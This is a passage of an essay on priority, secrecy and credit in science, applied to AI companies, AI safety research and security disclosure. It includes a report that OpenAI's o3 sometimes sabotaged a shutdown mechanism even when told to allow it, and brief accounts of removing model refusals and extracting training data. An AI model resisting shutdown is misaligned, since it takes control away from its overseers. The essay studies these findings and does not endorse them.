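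None of them could publish. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and a way of agreeing on keys much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, announced a method almost the same as Cocks's, which became known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not name its three employees until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the methods had carried the Americans' names for two decades. Both American teams later won Turing Awards, and the three Britons received a milestone plaque from the engineering society IEEE in 2010.

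GCHQ kept its research secret to keep an advantage over other countries, and it stood to gain no scientific credit by doing so. The priority rule gave Ellis, Cocks and Williamson a strong reason to publish, but GCHQ decided what they could publish.

### What AI companies withhold

Researchers at AI companies are in a similar position, although their employers publish far more than GCHQ did. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that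 a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind restricted publication to keep a competitive edge, though DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research. The scientists' account supports the view that the company was secretive for strategic and commercial reasons. The pursuit of credit seems to have worked against this secrecy, as a former researcher complained that being unable to publish would kill a scientist's career. Researchers can easily lose priority during a six-month embargo when a rival's paper may be weeks away.

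Other companies have also become less open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop comes from stricter criteria and a different set of companies, but stricter criteria don't explain why fewer companies agreed to submit a transparency report. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed in 2024, and only 30% did in 2025. Two companies, IBM and Writer, improved their scores considerably.

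A score doesn't show why a company withholds information. It might hide its training data because rivals would copy it, because copyright owners would sue, or because documenting it is tedious. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without describing the model's design or training data, it cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. These reasons are consistent with secrecy that was mainly commercial and strategic, and partly precautionary.

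Companies do disclose some of their results. Gill, in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, analysed a two-stage commercial race and found that the leader may disclose a promising result to persuade its rival to drop out, but hide a very good one. The leader becomes more secretive when the rival can learn more from the disclosure. This may help explain why AI companies readily publish test scores but are reluctant to publish training methods, which help rivals much more.

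### METR's redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can withhold even from a report meant to inform the public. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

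Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers therefore have to take an important judgement by METR largely on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

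A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that Anthropic could still show the committee the report in confidence despite its commercial sensitivity, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

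Anthropic's stated reasons best support a commercial and strategic explanation for its secrecy, though it may also have been acting out of caution. White also recalls in the letter that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on companies to "pace the frontier" and favours a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Somebody who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast would have reason not to help other developers go faster. But Anthropic would want to withhold the same information if it cared only about staying ahead, so we can't tell from the redactions which motive was stronger.

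Anthropic had the right to veto or cut METR's October review of how the company assesses misalignment, the risk that a model will act on aims its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions. The review drew only on a report Anthropic had written itself, so there was less to remove. Still, redacting some of METR's work but not this review is what one would expect from a company that mainly wants to protect its research methods.

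Competition for credit is a poor explanation for these redactions, because they keep Anthropic's researchers from getting credit. When the company introduced its model Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers working without significant help from AI, but declined to describe the advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation that the details are "research-sensitive". If a university team makes the same advance and publishes it, that team will get the credit under the priority rule.

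### Dating a secret with a hash

A researcher who has to keep a result secret can later prove that she had it by a certain date. Galileo's anagrams were a poor way to do this. The French Academy's sealed notes worked well but required an academy, while a hash commitment requires only a computer. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a code to the file or to find two files with the same code.

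1. The researcher writes down the result in a file.
2. She generates a long random string, called a salt, and adds it to the file.
3. She runs the hash function on the salted file and gets a 64-character code.
4. She posts the code somewhere that supplies a date she can't alter, and keeps the file and the salt private.
5. When she is ready, she publishes the salted file. Anyone can run the same function on it and check that the code matches.

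The salt prevents rivals from guessing the answer. Suppose a chemist commits to the name of one molecule out of 10,000 plausible candidates. Without a salt, a rival could hash all 10,000 names in less than a second and see which one matches her code. A salt of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

If Anthropic had posted a hash of its 3-SAT algorithm on the day it says Claude found it, outsiders wouldn't have to take the company's word for the date. But Anthropic would still have tied with OpenAI, because posting a hash doesn't make a result public.

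A hash doesn't show that the result is correct. René Blondlot could have hashed his papers on N rays as easily as he sealed his notes about them. A hash also doesn't show that the work was independent, because the file might contain an idea from somebody else's talk or a stolen draft. If the researcher loses the salt or changes a single character of the file, she can no longer use the hash as proof.

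Committing to many guesses is also an easy way to cheat. Somebody who wants to seem to have predicted the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can post 1,024 hashes, one for each combination of answers, and later open only the right one. Readers can guard against this by giving weight only to commitments from people who post them all in one place and open every one. The trick is much less useful for a theorem with a full proof, since a lucky guess doesn't supply the proof.

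If colleagues gave full credit for commitments, they would also encourage secrecy. In the example of two equal teams and two equal steps, Team A expects 1.5 units if it publishes its first step and 1.25 if it hides it. If a hash let A keep the credit for the first step while hiding it, A would expect 1.75 from hiding, so A and every team in its position would hide the step. A hash is better suited to work that its author has another good reason to hold back, as the physicists did in 1940.

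## Credit, speed and restraint in AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, so their findings may be urgent warnings or could help somebody misuse a model. They also publish in unusual places. Companies put safety test results in system cards, which are reports released alongside a new model, or on their own websites. Many other researchers post on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Forum's founders chose a website because they thought it could allow faster and more thorough review than a journal.

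*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how researchers shared work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Until mid-2023, most of them shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely on arXiv. Some people in the field argued against publishing at all, because the results might help others build dangerous AI.

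### The refusal dispute

In April 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported on the forums that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks had co-written *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper on reading and controlling the internal states of language models. They commented that a section of the paper and a demonstration in its code repository had already shown exactly the same thing. The forum post didn't cite the paper.

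Arditi's group replied that it had read that section carefully before writing. It said the section was about making one model refuse more reliably, whereas the post was about making many models refuse less. The group said it hadn't known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model. But it agreed that it should have cited the paper, and it added a section on related work.

Hendrycks also objected that the post told readers how to cite it. He argued that if authors could earn citations for posts that ignored earlier work, everyone would have a reason to claim ideas by posting daily notes. The group removed the citation instructions.

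The claim of duplication was weak, because getting a result to work reliably on many models is a contribution even if someone has shown something similar on one. The complaint about the missing citation was much stronger, and the group conceded it within days. Hendrycks wrote that a fair citation in the eventual paper would settle the matter, and the paper cited *Representation Engineering* when it appeared that June.

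Bystanders joined in, as they did in Merton's cases, but forum readers can also vote, and they quickly downvoted Hendrycks's comment to −18. He thought they were punishing him for applying academic standards. One commenter, who knew everyone in the group, thought both sides had wrongly assumed bad faith.

*Representation Engineering* had itself drawn a similar complaint. Yonatan Belinkov, who studies language models at the Technion in Israel, welcomed the paper in 2023 but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

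### Sparse autoencoders

The two teams that published on sparse autoencoders in the autumn of 2023 were more generous to each other. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that redescribes the model's activity using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, turn a list of activity levels **x** into feature strengths **c**, and then rebuild **x** from **c** as closely as possible. Training minimises

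‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α Σ *c*ᵢ,

where **x̂** is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features. If α is 0.1, for example, ten features at strength 1 cost 1.0 and three cost 0.3. The network will therefore use three unless doing so raises the squared error by more than 0.7. One of the features it found responded only to apostrophes.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had posted an interim report on this approach on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Cunningham's team, which included Sharkey, put its paper on arXiv in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own about three weeks later. The idea and basic equations were much the same, but the demonstrations differed. Cunningham's team mainly studied the information passed between layers of existing models, and had mixed success with the neurons inside the layers. Anthropic studied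 the neurons inside a one-layer model.

The teams described the idea's origins differently. Cunningham and colleagues say the forum report motivated their work. One of them wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams had followed the report's lead. Anthropic's paper acknowledged the forum reports and Cunningham's manuscript, but described them as independent investigations prompted by Anthropic's 2022 work on why neurons respond to several things. The forum report was published first, but the public dates don't show when Anthropic began or what its researchers had read. Nobody seems to have accused either team of copying.

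Both teams used existing mathematics. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to model vision in the 1990s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to a language model in 2021, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A commenter on the forum version of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, listed closely related work and asked whether they had searched the academic literature. The arXiv paper cites the first two works on the list, and if the comment prompted those citations, it served as informal peer review.

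### Language researchers who had been there first

Researchers in language processing began studying the insides of language models in about 2016. They had a workshop from 2018 and a track at the main ACL conference from 2020. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image networks, where the approach was new. Olah and others turned to language models in 2021, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newcomers often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings.

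One of their examples is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from a different input to find out what that part does. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, traced it to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials also tended to start their history in 2021 or 2022, so a student who relied on them would not have known to cite earlier work.

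Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, but they defend the newcomers fairly. Language researchers rarely appeared on the forums, and many didn't know the forum community existed. The newcomers may have taken their absence as a lack of interest. ACL's anonymity period also discouraged forum researchers from submitting to its conferences. The newcomers made discoveries of their own, such as how pairs of components work together to continue a repeated pattern, and they attracted students and money to the whole subject. Many established researchers have since started calling their own work "mechanistic".

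As with backpropagation, the people who popularized the subject got credit that earlier researchers thought was theirs. Saphra and Wiegreffe support their account with examples and social media posts, which show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

### Whether forum posts count as prior work

In the refusal dispute, a researcher who had written an earlier post on the same problem argued that people should be free to share updates on a forum without fully reviewing the literature. Hendrycks agreed, as long as they didn't expect anyone to cite the updates.

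His condition is too strict. If Sharkey's team had left out every reference, Cunningham's team would still have owed it credit for the idea. ACL's rule that authors must credit anything that influenced them works better for forum posts too. Authors who claim in a post that their result is new should also search for earlier work first. (Forum posts are also imperfect records. Hendrycks's request for a citation, for instance, was something he added to his first comment after the group had replied to it.)

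Some researchers already cite forum posts in formal papers. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists the 2022 forum report alongside the papers by Cunningham's team and Anthropic. A count across many papers would be better evidence than this one bibliography.

Authors can also tell readers how seriously to take a post. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat its short notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper.

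A new journal, the Alignment Journal, aims to combine formal review with some of the speed of the forums. Its organizers argue in *An alignment journal features and policies* that online feedback is uneven, that all but the most popular posts often get no deep expert review, and that universities don't reward experts for giving it. They plan to pay and credit reviewers and have them write a summary of each paper, according to *An alignment journal coming soon*. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* lists eight senior editors at launch. Paying and crediting reviewers addresses mathematicians' complaint about checking AI companies' proofs for nothing. A specialist paid to read a paper closely is also more likely to notice a missing reference, though this won't settle who had an idea first.

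### How security researchers get credit for waiting

Software security has long rewarded people who hold back a dangerous finding. Under coordinated disclosure, somebody who finds a flaw reports it privately to the program's maintainers, then keeps quiet until they release a fix or a deadline passes, often after 90 days. The finder can then publish. A public advisory describes the flaw, usually under a number from the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and names the finder.

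The finder risks little by waiting, because the private report is dated and the maintainers can confirm it. The deadline also gives the maintainers a reason to hurry. The priority rule offers no such protection to a scientist who delays publishing a result.

The arrangement depends on maintainers being able to keep up with the reports, and AI has made flaws much cheaper to find.

### Thousands of reports and a few hundred fixes

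In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger. Each ledger entry starts as a hash, but the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash.

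*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November the ledger showed 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The figures come from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that only 15 of those fixes were new since September.

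Anthropic's dashboard shows something different. The May figures below for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard's text that Openwall (2026) posted. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
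| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The dashboard shows that maintainers patched 208 more flaws between September and November, not 15. The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, but Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the data. It adds that the ledger never includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make in their own software. Even on the more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

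Anthropic couldn't keep up with its own findings either. By November, the outside firms it hires had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which shifts more of the work to them.

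If a finding isn't reported right away, somebody else may report it first. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,650 in November.

Finding flaws takes less work than checking and fixing them, which explains this more simply than competition for credit does. Credit could still explain some of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", and a total of 37,966 makes a better headline than 629. But a company that wanted its name on as many advisories as possible would hurry to report its findings before anyone else did, and Anthropic has left most of its findings in a queue.

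### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, provides a rough test of whether rewards cause floods. From April 2019 it paid people who reported genuine security flaws, spending over $100,000 on 87 of them. More than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI. LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying.

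Reports fell off at first. In March curl moved its reporting system back to HackerOne, and reports resumed at about twice the 2025 rate. This time, though, about 15% or 16% of them were genuine, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Later that spring, he said in *The pressure* that curl was getting more than one report a day and that he spent nearly all his time on them.

Removing curl's bounty did not stop the flood of reports. It may have put off some of the worst reporters, but Stenberg said in etn.se's *New problem* that reports had improved mainly because the tools had, and many other projects noticed the same change. Bounties also do not fully explain the number of reports. In the year before curl dropped its bounty, its reports rose sharply, while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly.

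curl's experience says less about credit, since it still names the people who find real flaws. It is also only one project, and it changed its platform and its payments at the same time.

In the autumn, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports. By early November, curl had made 34 of them public. Of those, it had confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet assessed nine. VulnCheck contrasts this with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are valid. The contrast is a little unfair if the outside firms hadn't reviewed these reports. Six confirmed out of 25 assessed is also better than the usual rate among curl's reporters, but someone still had to read all 25 reports.

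### Warnings that needed revising

Safety researchers may publish early because they think people need a warning, whether or not they have a rival. In the timing model for premature publication, this motive would work like a penalty for every week of delay.

In May 2025 the research group Palisade announced on X that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, including in 7 of the 100 runs in which its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. News organisations covered the claim widely. In July, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported on the Alignment Forum that the sabotage disappeared once the instructions said clearly that shutting down took priority over the task. Palisade ran more tests and found that some other models still resisted under explicit instructions. o3 had behaved as Palisade first reported, but confusion about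 the instructions became a much more likely explanation.

A second case involved a plain mistake. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign. It first said Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Palisade could have tested clearer instructions first, and Anthropic could have checked a number. Neither case shows that the authors feared being scooped or thought they were publishing too soon. Two cases are only anecdotal evidence, but they do suggest that a public forum can help, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda's reply appeared within about two months, far sooner than most journals would have published it.

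### Publishing findings that could cause harm

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness about AI research was mostly good in the short term, because more people could use the results. In the longer term, he thought, it might keep the leading developers so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. He made an exception for safety research, which he thought developers should generally share.

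This exception doesn't settle what to do with safety research that also helps attackers. In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether attackers would have found a result without its publication, how well attackers and defenders could each use it, and whether a defence exists and can spread quickly. Disclosing a software flaw usually favours defenders because a maintainer can issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the habits of computer security, because misuse of AI may exploit things that are harder to patch, such as people's willingness to believe what they read.

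In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists had built and released a model of about the same size.

Anthropic has gone further with Mythos. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had access in early April 2026. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that Anthropic reorganized its restricted access into three tiers in October. The case for caution is stronger than it was for GPT-2, because Mythos finds real flaws that attackers could use before anyone fixes them.

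The opposing argument is that outsiders can't judge claims they can't test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects to a company that withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic can't safely publish unpatched flaws, but it could release more evidence that wouldn't help attackers, such as comparisons with other models on flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses Schneier's objection. Garrity could find the mismatched totals only because Anthropic had published them. He could also see that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that highly.

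Independent security firms face the same choice on a smaller scale. In November 2026 the firm Calif disclosed a serious flaw in Java but withheld its attack code for the affected applications. The Hacker News (2026) reports that other laboratories had so far reproduced crashes and a memory leak, but not Calif's main claim, that an attacker could run their own code. Withholding the code protects users who haven't yet updated, but others must take part of the claim on trust.

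Competition for credit seems, if anything, to encourage finders to publicize these findings rather than keep them secret. Alt Security, another firm, got publicity without publishing the dangerous details. It told *Newsweek* that month about dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems, when many of the flaws still had no fix. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, says that the firm had publicly identified only five, all with fixes available, and had reported the rest privately.

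### Flaws that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure works less well when the flaw is in an AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 10% chance of finding a software flaw independently within 90 days. If the finder publishes immediately, every attacker learns of the flaw before any user is protected. If the finder waits for a patch, users face the 10% risk for 90 days and can then protect themselves. But if there is still no fix after 90 days, as can happen with an AI model, waiting has only delayed the point at which publication leaves users exposed.

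In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT could be made to reveal parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, following the practice of security researchers. They explained that blocking their attack wouldn't fix the underlying flaw, because the model would still have memorized the data. Removing memorized data from a model can mean retraining it.

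Researchers may also be unsure whom to tell about a weakness, since it may affect models from several companies. A developer can't recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download, so a private warning about the refusal result could have done little for copies already in circulation.

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers accept standardized flaw reports from outsiders, promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and support a centre that would pass each report to every company affected. This would help researchers establish when they reported a flaw and reach the right people, but somebody would still have to decide how long to wait before publishing when no fix is coming. Ninety days is a reasonable time to write a patch. For a flaw that needs a new model, the finder could publish a general warning under their own name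 and give the working details only to people who can test or repair the affected systems. Other researchers would then have to credit a finding they can't fully check.
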